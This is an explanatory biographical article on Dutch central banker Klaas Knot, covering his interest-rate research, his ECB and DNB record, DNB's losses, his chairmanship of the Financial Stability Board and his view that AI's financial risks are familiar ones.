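# Klaas Knot: Dutch central banker and former chair of the Financial Stability Board

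## How did Klaas Knot become head of the Dutch central bank?

Klaas Knot (born 1967) is a Dutch economist who was president of De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, from July 2011 to June 2025. He also chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from December 2021 until mid-2025, according to the think tank Bruegel's profile *Klaas Knot*. In November 2026 he became a formal candidate for the presidency of the European Central Bank (ECB). His career is relevant to how financial authorities treat artificial intelligence because he ran DNB, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds that use AI, and because the FSB considered AI as a possible threat to the financial system while he was its chair.

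DNB helps to carry out monetary policy for the euro and supervises Dutch banks, insurers and pension funds. The ECB Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's Executive Board and the heads of the national central banks, sets interest rates for the euro area. The president of DNB therefore has a seat on the Council automatically, and European law forbids the Dutch government to tell the president how to vote there. Knot sat on the Council for 14 years. He took part in more than 330 meetings, according to *Monetary policy and financial stability* by the Council's president, Lagarde (2025). In *From Frankfurt with love*, a lecture on those years, Knot (2025) described the job as maintaining "price stability by responding to different kinds of shocks".

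The FSB covers more countries but has weaker powers. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, monitors the global financial system for the G20 group of large economies, and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. Its chair usually holds a national post at the same time, as Knot did.

### Research on interest rates

Knot comes from Onderdendam, a village in the province of Groningen, and studied economics at the University of Groningen from 1985 to 1991, including an exchange in Pavia in 1990. He graduated cum laude, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Curriculum vitae of prof.dr. K.H.W. Knot*, and stayed on as a doctoral researcher until 1995. His thesis was titled "Fiscal policy and interest rates in the European Community", according to his entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of professors, *prof. dr. K.H.W. Knot, 1967*.

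Knot studied differences between European countries' interest rates before the euro, and how far each was explained by expectations about exchange rates and by government budget deficits. From 1979, many of these countries kept their currencies within narrow bands around agreed exchange rates, under the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) of the European Monetary System. A government could still devalue by moving to a lower agreed rate, and foreigners who held its bonds then lost money. Investors therefore wanted more interest from countries whose currencies they distrusted, and they compared those countries with Germany.

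The difference between the interest rates that two governments pay on comparable bonds is called a yield spread. To a first approximation it has two parts:

yield spread = expected depreciation per year + risk premium

Suppose, for example, that a country's ten-year bonds yield 7.0% and Germany's yield 6.0%, a spread of 1.0 percentage point. If investors see a 30% chance that the country will devalue by 20% within the ten years, their expected loss is 0.30 × 20% = 6%, or 0.6 points a year. The remaining 0.4 points are a risk premium, which compensates investors for the chance that the government will not repay and for uncertainty about the currency.

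But economists can observe only the spread, so they have to assume something about the premium to infer investors' expectations. If an economist assumed that the invented country's premium was zero, they would count the full percentage point as expected depreciation. That would imply 10% depreciation over ten years and a 50% chance of the same devaluation, when the true chance was 30%.

Knot and three Groningen colleagues made that assumption in an article on the guilder, then the Dutch currency. *De rentetermijnstructuur in een doelzone wisselkoerssysteem* (Dijkstra, de Haan and colleagues, 1995) treated the premium as negligible inside an exchange-rate band and compared Dutch and German money-market rates for loans of one to twelve months between 1983 and 1993. The Dutch rates were 0.37 to 0.45 percentage points higher on average, which the four economists thought might point to a fear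 of devaluation. The guilder had fallen against the mark only twice since 1979, by 2% each time. If investors had in mind a third fall of that size, a twelve-month gap of 0.37 points would mean they put its chance at a little under one in five in any year.

The article tested a theory by the Swedish economist Lars Svensson. In his theory, investors who fully trust a band expect a currency near its weak edge to recover, so they accept a lower interest rate on it. The effect should be smaller for longer loans, because the band limits the currency's total movement and a longer loan spreads that movement over more time. In the Dutch figures for the whole decade, the interest rate gap with Germany was, if anything, slightly larger when the guilder was weak, the opposite of the first prediction. The estimates for the whole period agreed with Svensson only in part, but those for the calm years 1988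 to 1992 agreed fully. *The Term Structure of Interest Differentials in a Target Zone* (Knot, Dijkstra and de Haan, 1999) later let the risk of devaluation change over time and added Belgium, Denmark, France and Italy. Svensson's version fitted the results for Denmark, the Netherlands and, during its stable period, Belgium. The model with changing risk fitted the results for France and Italy better.

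In *The fundamental determinants of interest rate differentials in the ERM*, Knot (1998) studied which economic conditions made investors fear a devaluation in six countries, the five above and Ireland. He used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the past values of every variable help to predict all the others, to test whether a country's past deficits or inflation improved the forecast of its interest gap with Germany. Inflation, budget deficits and unemployment all had a significant effect in almost every country. In a companion article, *The Credibility of the European Exchange-Rate Mechanism*, Knot and colleagues (1998) pooled data from the participating countries and found that the same three variables had affected the credibility of the exchange-rate system as a whole.

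Deficits can also raise interest rates independently of the exchange rate. A government that borrows more competes with firms and households for the same savings, which pushes up interest rates. In *Fiscal Policy and Interest Rates in the European Union*, the book that grew out of his thesis, Knot concluded that the growth of European deficits since the early 1970s had raised long-term interest rates throughout the Union, and that low rates required balanced budgets. Once capital moves freely, a small country can borrow abroad at the going rate, so its deficit has little separate effect on its own interest rate and instead raises the rate that everybody pays. Using daily data, Knot and de Haan also found that forecasts of larger German deficits pushed up German interest rates.

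Other economists have disputed the link. Vieira (2004), in *The Deficit–Interest Rate Connection*, ran causality tests on six countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, for 1950 to 1996. Deficits helped to predict the nominal interest rate only in Italy. In every country except Britain, interest rates affected deficits, because a government with a large debt pays more when rates rise. In Belgium, a fall of one percentage point in the average rate on the public debt cut the deficit by 1.3% of national income. This is a serious problem for any study that relies only on deficits and interest rates rising together. It is less of a problem for Knot's claim about Europe as a whole, since a weak link within each country is roughly what one would expect if savings cross borders, an argument for which Vieira cites Knot. But the size of the effect, and so the case for balanced budgets, is less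 certain than the book's conclusion suggests.

The same arithmetic applied to spreads after the euro replaced national currencies. If investors believe a monetary union is permanent, the 0.6 points for expected depreciation in the invented example disappear, leaving only the compensation for default risk. When investors began to doubt in 2012 that the euro would last, part of the compensation for expected depreciation returned, and by then Knot was one of the people who had to respond.

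### Posts from 1995 to 2011

Knot joined DNB in 1995 as an economist in its monetary and economic policy department. In 1998 he moved to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington, where he continued his research, worked in one of the European departments and helped to set up the desk for the euro area, which came into being in January 1999. *Co-Movements in Long-Term Interest Rates* (Knot and Berk, 1999) found that, between 1975 and 1997, bond yields in the major currencies had not begun to move more closely together, beyond the increase that came with the opening of financial markets in the early 1980s.

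Knot spent the next ten years away from monetary policy. He returned to DNB in 1999 as head of the strategy department in its supervision directorate, where he worked on how the bank should oversee financial firms. In 2002 he became director of supervisory development at the Pensions and Insurance Supervisory Board in Apeldoorn, then a separate authority. (The World Economic Forum's *Klaas Knot* gives 2003 as the start date, while DNB's CV gives 2002. A move in December 2002 would explain the difference.) The two supervisors merged in 2004, which brought Knot back to DNB for a third time, as director of the supervisory policy division.

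He held that post until 2009. From 2004 to 2008 he also chaired the financial stability committee of the European insurance and pension supervisors. From 2006 to 2009 he chaired a group on risk management and modelling at the Basel Committee, which writes the global standards for bank capital. He was also a part-time professor of money and banking at Groningen from 2005.

In 2009, soon after the Dutch state had rescued banks, Knot left for the Ministry of Finance as director of financial markets and deputy treasurer-general. In *A hawk's education*, a profile of Knot as a policymaker, Jones (2026) writes that the ministry sought him out as a specialist in liquidity, the ability of banks to meet payments as they fall due, and that his time there hardened his existing fiscal conservatism. Jones describes him as treasurer-general, the top post in the department, but according to DNB he was the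 deputy.

### The appointment of 2011

Nout Wellink, DNB's president since 1997, was due to complete his second seven-year term on 1 July 2011. By then three failures had damaged DNB's reputation as a supervisor. DNB had let three foreign banks buy and break up ABN Amro, one of the largest Dutch banks, in 2007, and a year later the Dutch state had to nationalise part of it. Icesave, an internet savings bank run from Iceland, collapsed in 2008, soon after it began taking Dutch deposits. DSB Bank, a consumer lender, went bankrupt in 2009. DNB had given DSB its banking licence in 2005 despite serious flaws in the lender's risk management.

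The lawyer Michiel Scheltema then led an official inquiry into DSB, and the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, debated its report together with a plan to change DNB's culture. *Knot unties succession conundrum*, written at the Hague think tank HCSS shortly before Knot took office, reports that politicians had asked for Wellink's resignation in 2010 and that leading economists thought he had been in charge too long, after almost 30 years on the board. The finance minister, Jan Kees de Jager, ruled out a third term. He also decided that DNB's head of supervision should in future have equal rank with the president, but the government told the Tweede Kamer that the board would still decide by majority and that the president would have the casting vote.

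The cabinet chose Knot on 20 May 2011, although he was not on DNB's first list of candidates. *DNB presenteert kandidaten voor opvolging* (Couwenbergh and Willems, 2011) reported on 8 April, citing several sources, that DNB had put forward Lex Hoogduin, Jeroen Kremers and Kees van Dijkhuizen. Hoogduin sat on DNB's board and was Wellink's favourite.

Accounts differ on whose choice Knot was. According to HCSS, DNB had discreetly suggested Hoogduin, the government ignored the suggestion, and after months of stalemate Knot, to his own surprise, got the job as "the perfect outsider". Eduard Bomhoff, a Dutch economist and a severe critic of Knot's presidency, writes in *Na 14 jaar Klaas Knot kan De Nederlandsche Bank nauwelijks nog dieper zinken* that De Jager preferred to appoint one of his own officials. DutchNews.nl's *Senior civil servant to take over as central bank president* (2011) likewise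 described Knot as a close adviser to the minister. De Jager himself called Knot "my first choice and also the central bank's first choice", in a statement carried by Risk.net's *Surprise choice for Dutch central bank chief*. According to Central Banking's report of the same title, the cabinet followed a recommendation from DNB's supervisory and governing boards.

Both versions can be true at different times. The boards did eventually recommend Knot, but the list of 8 April makes it hard to believe that they had wanted him from the start. Most likely, they put his name forward once it was clear that the minister would not accept Hoogduin, who resigned.

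Knot was only partly an outsider. He had never sat on DNB's board, and it helped him that he had left the bank in 2009 and spent the two years before his appointment at the ministry, while DNB took the blame for the crisis. Jones calls him "untainted by the DNB's crisis-era failings". But he had worked at the bank for about twelve years in all, and he ran its supervisory policy division from 2004 to 2009, when all three failures occurred. A policy division works at some distance from the people who license and inspect particular banks, and neither HCSS nor the pensions magazine IPE, which both reviewed the three cases when he was chosen, connected him with any of them.

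The main political parties welcomed the choice as a new start. Economists were less enthusiastic, HCSS reported, because Knot lacked monetary experience and DNB was losing most of its senior people in European monetary affairs during a debt crisis, with Wellink, Hoogduin and the retiring head of banking supervision all leaving. The objection had some force, because although Knot's research had been almost entirely about interest rates and currencies, he had last worked on monetary policy in 1999. But the politicians wanted a supervisor in 2011. Besides Knot, they got Jan Sijbrand, a mathematician and former chief risk officer at the bank NIBC, who became head of supervision.

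A decree of 24 June appointed Knot president from 1 July 2011, according to *Benoeming en ontslag directie DNB* (2011) in the Staatscourant, the official gazette. He was 44 and had a seven-year term, with a basic salary of €315,000, compared with €407,000 for his predecessor, Wellink. When he took office, three eurozone countries were relying on emergency loans.

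## What did he do as president of the Dutch central bank?

On the ECB Governing Council, Knot at first sided with a small group around Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's central bank. Its members were known as hawks, policymakers who tend to favor higher interest rates to hold down inflation. In November 2026, when Knot said that the ECB should probably keep to "a hawkish course", Nieuws.nl's *Knot* (2026) still noted that economists had often counted him among the hawks.

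Knot divides his time on the Council into a debt crisis, a period of very low inflation and a period of very high inflation, according to *Monetary policy in perspective* (2026), LSE's notice for a lecture he gave in London. The label fits only some of his positions in those years.

### The debt crisis and OMT

In 2011 Knot thought that the ECB should let the market set the price of government debt. He expected governments facing higher interest rates to cut spending or raise taxes, which would bring the rates down again. Jones writes that the first year on the Council changed Knot's mind. The ECB bought €140 billion of Italian and Spanish bonds against Weidmann's wishes and gave banks about €1 trillion in three-year loans. In DNB's *Interview Klaas Knot met de Financial Times* (2025), Knot recalled that the Council also tried public statements and talks with governments, "and each time the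 crisis came back".

By the summer of 2012, fear that the euro might break up had brought back the currency risk that Knot studied in his thesis. This was a problem for the ECB because the euro area has one currency and one central bank, but each government issues its own debt. Banks and firms in a country usually pay interest rates that move with their government's. If the ECB cuts its rate by 0.5 percentage points and German bond yields fall by as much, but Spain's spread over Germany widens by 2 points, borrowing in Spain becomes 1.5 points more expensive, although the ECB meant to make it cheaper.

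A panic can also cause the default that investors fear. A government with a debt of 120% of national income pays an extra 1.2% of national income a year for each percentage point that its interest rate rises, once it has refinanced the whole debt. It may be able to afford an interest rate of 3% but not 7%.

On 26 July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. He had kept the plan behind those words from most of the Council. The plan became Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), which the ECB announced in September. Under OMT the ECB offered to buy a troubled government's bonds in the market, with no preset limit, if the government accepted a reform programme from the euro area's rescue fund. Weidmann opposed it. Knot said in *From Frankfurt with love* that he was "fully in favour", although in other circumstances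 he would have preferred a different policy.

He argued that the ECB cannot keep prices stable across the euro area if its interest rate decisions affect countries unevenly, and that in a panic it can prevent this only by acting as a lender of last resort, an institution that lends or buys when no one else will. The rescue fund was not enough on its own because it had a fixed size and investors could work out when it would run out, whereas a central bank can always create more euros. The crisis had also weakened Knot's trust in gradual market discipline. Greece's borrowing costs rose faster than any government could repair its budget. Before the crisis, Jones notes, Greece had paid only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points more than Germany to borrow, and three years later it paid over 5 points more.

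Knot insisted on the conditions, and according to Jones he negotiated them while Weidmann stayed out of the design. The conditions were meant to deal with the debts that had caused the panic, and they gave Knot an answer to Dutch politicians who thought he was abandoning Germany. The ECB has never had to buy a bond under OMT. Spreads fell after the announcement, as one would expect if fear of a break-up had been driving them.

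The usual objection is that a government with such a buyer behind it has less reason to balance its budget. In 2025 Knot replied that markets had still reacted to political events in several countries, so discipline had survived. Jones's figures make this less certain, since the fall of three French governments and the prospect of a nationalist president added only about 0.1 points to France's spread. Jones also cites Jordan Bardella, leader of France's Rassemblement National, whose 2025 budget plan assumed that the ECB would buy bonds. But Bardella was counting on ordinary asset purchases, which carry no conditions, so his plan also supports the case for the conditions Knot wanted. Knot held to his 2012 view. As a candidate for the ECB presidency, he said he would "not hesitate" to act in a debt crisis, according to The Irish Times' *ECB contender Klaas Knot ‘will not hesitate’ to act* (2026).

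### Bond buying and the dissent of 2019

After the debt crisis, inflation fell well below the ECB's aim of just under 2%. The Council discussed charging banks for the money they deposit at the central bank, which members from countries with large savings considered close to theft. Knot proposed that DNB and the Bank of Italy, which usually disagreed, write a joint paper on the arguments for and against. According to Jones, the paper calmed the debate. In June 2014 the ECB cut its deposit rate to −0.1%. Knot came to see negative rates as usable, provided banks stayed profitable and did not pass the charge on to ordinary savers. He also hoped they would make large asset purchases unnecessary.

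In 2015 the ECB began to buy bonds every month under its asset purchase programme (APP), also called quantitative easing. When a central bank buys long-term bonds, fewer remain for other investors, who then accept a lower return for tying up their money. Long-term interest rates fall, which should lead households and firms to borrow and spend more. By the end of 2018 the ECB had bought €2.6 trillion of securities, yet inflation excluding energy and food had risen only from just under 1% to just over 1% in those four years.

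In a 2022 letter, Knot cited an estimate that the purchases had cut the ten-year interest rate by 0.95 percentage points. He doubted that cheaper loans would lead to higher inflation, because once borrowing costs no longer hold anyone back, lowering them further makes little difference. He thought that purchases could prevent deflation but were poor at raising inflation from 1% to 2%, and that they pushed up asset prices and exposed central banks to losses. Nobody knows what inflation would have been without the purchases, so the inflation figures for 2015 to 2018 are weak evidence for either side.

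The dispute became public in September 2019. The ECB cut its deposit rate to −0.5% and restarted asset purchases at €20 billion a month, for the first time without an end date, according to ING's *ECB* (2019). The next day Knot issued a statement calling the package "disproportionate to the present economic conditions" (Financial Investigator, *DNB*, 2019). He argued that the economy was running at full capacity, wages were rising and credit was already cheap. He also saw a growing shortage of safe assets and excessive risk-taking in housing markets. He expected inflation to take longer to reach the ECB's aim, but saw no danger of deflation.

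Knot and Draghi disagreed mainly about whether conditions justified buying bonds, and less about what those conditions should be. Before the meeting, Knot said he was open to a rate cut and would support purchases if deflation risks returned, as BNN Bloomberg's *ECB's Knot Says Economy Doesn't Yet Warrant Resumption of QE* reported. Draghi believed that people had begun to expect very low inflation permanently, which would have met Knot's test. According to the ECB's account of the meeting, its staff had also lowered their 2020 growth forecast by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.2%. Later events cannot show who was right, because the pandemic reached Europe about four months after the new purchases began.

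About eight officials, including the French and German governors, opposed the purchases, according to Bloomberg's *ECB’s Knot Defends Going Public With QE Rebuke Amid Outcry*. Knot's public statement also drew criticism. He replied that his colleagues had known of it beforehand, and that open disagreement was better than "anonymous hearsay in the press". Ten days after the statement, he repeated his objections before the Dutch parliament, according to Meijer's *ECB's Knot* (2019).

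Low interest rates caused resentment in the Netherlands because of their effect on pensions. Dutch pension funds used market interest rates to calculate what they owed. A promise to pay €100 in 20 years counts as a debt of about €55 at an interest rate of 3%, but about €91 at 0.5%. Falling rates therefore made funds look short of money, and many could not raise pensions in line with inflation. Bomhoff and other economists wanted a fixed rate for the calculation, and he accuses Knot of ignoring them for 14 years. Knot answered in 2019 that the ECB could not adjust its policy to one country and that the Netherlands needed a pension system that could cope with low rates. "If I were 67, I would also be annoyed," he added. A fixed rate would have protected pensioners from swings in market rates, but it would not have added money to the funds. If investments earn less than the fixed rate for long,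 today's pensioners receive too much at the expense of younger members.

### The pandemic and high inflation

On 12 March 2020 the ECB added €120 billion to its asset purchases, but investors quickly doubted that this was enough. Six days later the Council met online and launched a separate €750 billion Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP). Knot hesitated because it meant giving up safeguards in the earlier programme "that were dear to me", but he supported it. In *Monetary policy responses to the corona crisis* that September, Knot (2020) called the ECB's response necessary and effective but warned against relying too heavily on any single measure.

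He was also among the first to want an end to the bond purchases. In April 2021 he told Bloomberg that the ECB should soon consider scaling them back. The Italian government, whose bonds the purchases supported, protested, and according to Jones he then kept his arguments inside the Council. The timing mattered because the ECB had promised not to raise interest rates until it had stopped adding to its bond holdings. Inflation climbed through 2021, but the ECB wound down its purchases only in the first half of 2022 and first raised rates that July.

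By then every hint of higher rates was widening Italy's spread. The Council created the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI) rather than raise rates more slowly for Italy's sake. The TPI allows the ECB to buy the bonds of a country whose spread rises further than its economy and public finances justify. The ECB could not use OMT for Italy, because OMT covers only countries in a rescue programme. Knot was one of the TPI's strongest advocates, Jones writes, and he told other hawks that without it they would not get an uninterrupted series of rate rises. The ECB raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4% in 14 months, and it has never used the TPI.

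Knot (2024) concluded from this, in *On Phronesis and Price Stability*, that central banks should separate the tools that make credit cheaper or more expensive from the tools that make sure a decision reaches every country. The two may have to move in opposite directions, as in July 2022, when the ECB was tightening credit while offering to buy bonds. This rule explains Knot's record better than the word "hawk" does. He backed bond buying whenever he saw a panic, in 2012, 2020 and 2022, and resisted it when the aim was to lift inflation by a few tenths of a point. In early 2024 he argued publicly for rate cuts of at least 1.5 points, starting that June. Jones calls him "a centrist with a hawkish lean", which seems fair. The lean is clearest in his views on when to stop buying bonds and when to stop raising rates.

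In 2025 Knot admitted that the Council had reacted late. He said it had underestimated the recovery and "remained in crisis mode a little bit too long", so that its purchases ended "quite late". This was partly because a central bank cannot leave a bond programme quickly without upsetting markets. But he did not think that faster action would have "mattered a lot", because energy prices contributed most to inflation. DNB (2025), the last annual report of his presidency, gives a similar result from DNB's own models, in which inflation would have risen only slightly less with earlier tightening. That result calls for some caution, because DNB took part in the decisions it was assessing.

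Knot told the Financial Times that inflation had been "slightly above 2%" before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put it at 5.1% that January. Without energy and food it was 2.3%, which may be the figure he had in mind. Energy was already the largest cause of the rise before the war, so his main argument still holds, but the invasion explains less of the inflation than he implied.

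Some economists think the last increase, a quarter of a point in September 2023, was unnecessary. Knot disagreed, saying the Council had wanted insurance because, after so much inflation, it was worse to stop too early than too late. He pointed out that by June 2025 inflation was close to 2% and showed no sign of settling below it, and that unemployment had barely risen. This is good evidence that the increase did little harm, though it does not prove that inflation would have stayed high without it.

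### DNB's losses

The rate rises turned the bonds that DNB had bought into a source of losses. A central bank pays for bonds by crediting the accounts that commercial banks hold with it. The bonds bring in a fixed income for years, while the interest on those accounts follows the ECB's deposit rate. Take a central bank that has bought €100 billion of bonds yielding 0.2%:

| ECB deposit rate | Income from bonds | Interest on banks' deposits | Result per year |
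|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | €0.2 billion | receives €0.5 billion | profit of €0.7 billion |
| 2% | €0.2 billion | pays €2.0 billion | loss of €1.8 billion |
| 4% | €0.2 billion | pays €4.0 billion | loss of €3.8 billion |

DNB was more exposed than most because it had bought mainly Dutch government bonds. Investors consider the Dutch state very safe, so its bonds pay little interest.

In a letter on 9 September 2022, *DNB's capital position*, Knot (2022) warned the finance minister, Sigrid Kaag, that DNB expected to lose about €9 billion over the following years. The estimate at the end of May had been €2.7 billion, but since then the ECB had raised its rates by 1.25 points and market rates had risen too. DNB had €11.3 billion to absorb losses, made up of €8.5 billion of capital and reserves and a special provision of €2.8 billion. If rates rose further, its capital could become negative,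 and in an extreme case the state might have to put in money. Kaag sent the letter to parliament two weeks later, with Tweede Kamer's *Toekomst financiële sector* (2022). In October a group of senators asked critical questions about the cost of the policy since 2015 (Eerste Kamer, 2022).

The forecast was about right. DNB lost almost €3.5 billion in 2023, which used up the provision, according to DNB (2024). The 2025 loss was smaller, at €967 million, because the deposit rate had fallen to 2%. DNB (2026) reports capital and reserves of €3.2 billion after that loss, about €8 billion less than its total buffers at the end of 2021. It expects further losses before a return to profit in 2029. Other central banks also lost money, including the ECB, which lost €7.9 billion in 2024 and €1.3 billion in 2025, according to ECB (2026).

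A central bank can operate with negative capital because it can always pay what it owes in its own currency, but euro area rules do not allow this for long. In December 2023 Knot and the finance minister agreed that DNB would rebuild its buffers from future profits. Taxpayers therefore pay through lost dividends rather than a rescue. DNB also owns gold worth €72.2 billion, nearly all of it unrealised gain, which it does not count towards its buffers.

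Knot's main defence was that the state had gained more than DNB lost. The Netherlands issued €267 billion of debt between 2015 and 2021, with an average maturity of 10.6 years. If bond buying lowered the interest rate on that debt by 0.95 percentage points, the saving over its life is about €27 billion, close to the €28 billion that DNB reports. This calculation is rough because it applies one euro-area estimate to all the Dutch debt issued in those seven years. It also leaves out savers and pension funds, who received less interest. Still, the saving would exceed DNB's losses even if the true effect were half as large.

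Knot warned about central bank balance sheets when he opposed asset purchases, and the losses support that warning. But he had supported the pandemic programmes, and he wrote to Kaag that these made the gap between interest paid and received especially wide.

### SNS Reaal, climate risk and Europe

The largest Dutch bank failure of Knot's presidency came early, on 1 February 2013, when the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, nationalised SNS Reaal, a bank and insurance group with heavy losses on property loans. DNB had given the group until the previous evening to find new capital. The rescue cost the state €3.7 billion, and shareholders lost their entire investment. In 2006 SNS had bought the property lender behind most of the losses. Knot was not yet president then, but he was already running DNB's supervisory policy division. The banking part of the group, now called ASN Bank, was still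 awaiting privatisation in June 2026, according to *Progress Report ASN Bank 2026* (2026) by NLFI, the foundation that manages the state's shares.

DNB was also early to treat climate change as a financial risk. A bank that lends to polluting companies can lose money if governments suddenly tax carbon or a new technology replaces the companies' products, and floods can damage the houses that secure its mortgages. In 2017 DNB helped to found the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, and DNB director Frank Elderson became the network's first chair. A year later DNB tested how an abrupt move away from fossil fuels would affect Dutch banks, insurers and pension funds. It later gave firms guidance on managing such risks and updated that guidance in July 2025.

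Bomhoff complains that for five years everything at Knot's DNB revolved around carbon dioxide, biodiversity and climate. The complaint is weak as a criticism of DNB's supervision, since a supervisor has to ask which loans might go bad. It is a stronger criticism of the climate targets for DNB's own investments. By the end of 2025, the carbon footprint of DNB's shares and corporate bonds was 65% below the 2019 level, already past the 50% target for 2030. But DNB concedes that the latest fall came mainly from financial factors, such as rising company values, and less from lower company emissions.

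Knot departed furthest from Dutch orthodoxy on European fiscal policy. In the 1990s he had concluded that low interest rates required balanced budgets. By 2025 he thought euro area governments had been wrong to all cut spending at once after the debt crisis, while the ECB was trying to stimulate the economy. He summed up the Dutch and German rule as OHIO ("Own House In Order") and added a second, UTAH ("Underspending Together Always Hurts").

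He also supported some common European financing, which most Dutch politicians reject. Lex Hoogduin, his rival for the presidency in 2011, was the best-known Dutch economist warning against eurobonds, debt that euro area countries would issue together. When journalists raised the subject in March 2025, Knot said that people sometimes hyperventilated about it. Bomhoff called this a worthless reply to serious arguments, and it did not answer them. Three months later, Knot gave the Financial Times a better answer, saying that European countries can provide some public goods, such as defence, more effectively together than separately, and then need a common way to pay for them. He said eurobonds could make sense in certain circumstances, but he preferred European taxes because the euro area already had "an awful lot of indebtedness".

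## What did he do as chair of the Financial Stability Board, and what has he said about AI?

In 2016 Knot became chair of the FSB's committee on vulnerabilities, which looks for weak points in the financial system, and in 2018 he became vice chair of the FSB itself. When he took over as chair on 2 December 2021, regulators had already agreed most of the bank reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. The FSB's main worry was now non-bank finance, which is lending and investing by firms other than banks, such as funds and insurers.

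### How non-bank finance spreads stress

In *On flood management and financial stability*, Knot (2024) linked three financial shocks to weaknesses that many non-bank firms share. In March 2020 investors around the world rushed to turn their holdings into cash, and central banks had to step in to keep markets working. In 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed. In 2022 the Bank of England had to buy British government bonds to stop a spiral of sales by funds that managed pension money.

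Many investment funds hold assets that take days or weeks to sell, such as corporate bonds, but let investors withdraw money every day. If investors expect losses, each has a reason to leave first, because those who leave early are paid close to the old price while those who stay bear the cost of selling assets in a hurry.

Borrowed money makes the sales larger. Suppose a hedge fund has €10 million of its own and borrows €90 million to hold bonds worth €100 million. If the bonds lose 2% of their value, they are worth €98 million and the fund's own money shrinks to €8 million. If its lenders let it hold no more than ten times its own money, it can keep only €80 million of bonds and has to sell €18 million, almost a fifth of its portfolio.

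Funds that use derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of something else, must also hand over cash when prices move against them. A fund without enough cash to meet this demand, known as a margin call, has to sell assets. Knot said in an interview with the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) at the London School of Economics that when the Bank of England simulated a market crisis, more than 90% of the sudden extra demand for cash came from margin calls. Each forced sale lowers the value of similar assets held by other funds, which then face withdrawals and margin calls too. Banks are exposed because they lend to these funds and provide the credit lines that the funds draw on in an emergency.

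Under Knot the FSB issued recommendations on each of these weaknesses. In 2023 it asked authorities to classify funds by how quickly they can sell their assets, and to match withdrawal terms to that speed. It then issued recommendations on margin calls and, as his term ended, on borrowing by non-banks. Knot compared the task with the Delta Works, the Dutch flood defences. These had been planned before the North Sea flood of 1953, but the government started building them only after the flood had killed almost 2,000 people. He thought governments were delaying in the same way over non-banks. The European Commission, for example, had decided not to revise its rules for money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which investors use much like bank accounts, although the United States had raised the amount of liquid assets they must hold.

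### Credit Suisse, crypto and unfinished reforms

The largest bank failure of his term was Credit Suisse's in March 2023, when customers withdrew their money and the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS. In *How is the water?*, his last speech as FSB chair, Knot (2025) called the failure of such an important international bank unprecedented and said that authorities still had difficulty dealing with failing banks more than 15 years after the financial crisis.

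In 2026 Knot treated Credit Suisse as a special case and blamed its failure on poor governance and misconduct. He thought all the banks under Basel III, the Basel Committee's latest rules, had withstood the steep rise in interest rates well. But those rules also applied to Credit Suisse, and four days before the sale the Swiss authorities had said it met its capital and liquidity requirements. Its failure is therefore also evidence that a bank can satisfy the rules and still lose its customers' trust.

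In July 2023, eight months after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, the FSB published recommendations for regulating crypto-assets. Their main principle is that the same activity with the same risk should face the same rules, whatever the technology. Knot had long held that crypto was too small to threaten the financial system. In June 2025 he said that it might be approaching "a tipping point", because ordinary investors could now buy it through exchange-traded funds and stablecoin issuers held substantial amounts of US government debt. Stablecoins are tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency. If many holders wanted their money back at once, the issuers would have to sell that debt.

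In the same speech he admitted that much of the work was unfinished. The financial system had held that spring when markets fell sharply after the US government announced new tariffs, but Knot said the FSB could not take credit for this, because its recommendations on non-banks were not yet fully in force. "Recommendations alone don't reduce systemic risk," he said. "Implementation does." A year later, when he also published a report on non-banks with Agustín Carstens, the former head of the Bank for International Settlements, he said many of the recommendations were still not fully in place. The FSB cannot compel its members to act, so this is only partly a criticism of its chair, but it does mean that his term did less to protect the financial system than its recommendations might suggest.

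### Early work on AI

The FSB first reported on AI in November 2017, while Knot chaired its vulnerabilities committee. The report covered uses such as credit scoring, trading and fraud detection. The FSB warned that if many firms relied on the same models and data, a shock could hit them as if they were a single institution.

DNB addressed individual firms in a July 2019 discussion paper, *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector*. It grouped its principles under soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency, and expected more from firms whose AI had a larger effect on customers or on the business. DNB also wanted a firm's board to be ultimately responsible for the firm's AI, a point Knot still made seven years later.

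### The speech of July 2024

Knot gave his fullest account of AI in *The AI adventure* (2024), a speech to a meeting of IMF and World Bank member countries in Moldova. His case for AI was mainly about productivity. Output per worker had grown slowly for years in much of the world, and he cited research in which AI raised it within companies and across several industries. He said the total effect was hard to predict and gave no estimate.

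Knot used IMF figures on jobs, which count a job as exposed if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks. Almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed, with 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. About half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies, or 30% of all jobs there, may suffer, while the other half could become more productive. Poorer countries face less disruption, but Knot warned that they are less able to benefit and could fall further behind. He wanted safety nets for people who lose their jobs, and a review of tax systems that favor replacing workers with machines.

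Knot said that Americans tend to look at the opportunities in a new technology and Europeans at the risks. He called for "a slightly more American attitude", arguing that adopting AI too slowly is also a risk. He added that his own job as FSB chair was still to monitor risks.

In June 2026 UBS published an article based on an interview with Knot. According to the article, spending on data centers, chips and energy supports American growth, but the timing of any broad rise in productivity remains unclear. The article mixes Knot's views with those of his interviewer, Max Castelli, so it is only a rough guide to what Knot thinks.

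### Are the risks of AI familiar?

In Moldova, Knot named four main risks from AI. The first is concentration, because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. He thought that most AI applications rested on "perhaps just three or four" models. The second is that a bank buying AI from outside depends on a company it does not control. The third is herding, since firms with similar models may all buy or sell at the same time. The fourth is model risk, the danger of loss from a model that is wrong, misused or impossible to explain.

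He argued that these were old risks "wearing new disguises", and that supervisors already had ways to assess them. This is convincing for most of the risks he listed, because banks relied on outside computer companies and used faulty models long before generative AI, and supervisors have rules for both.

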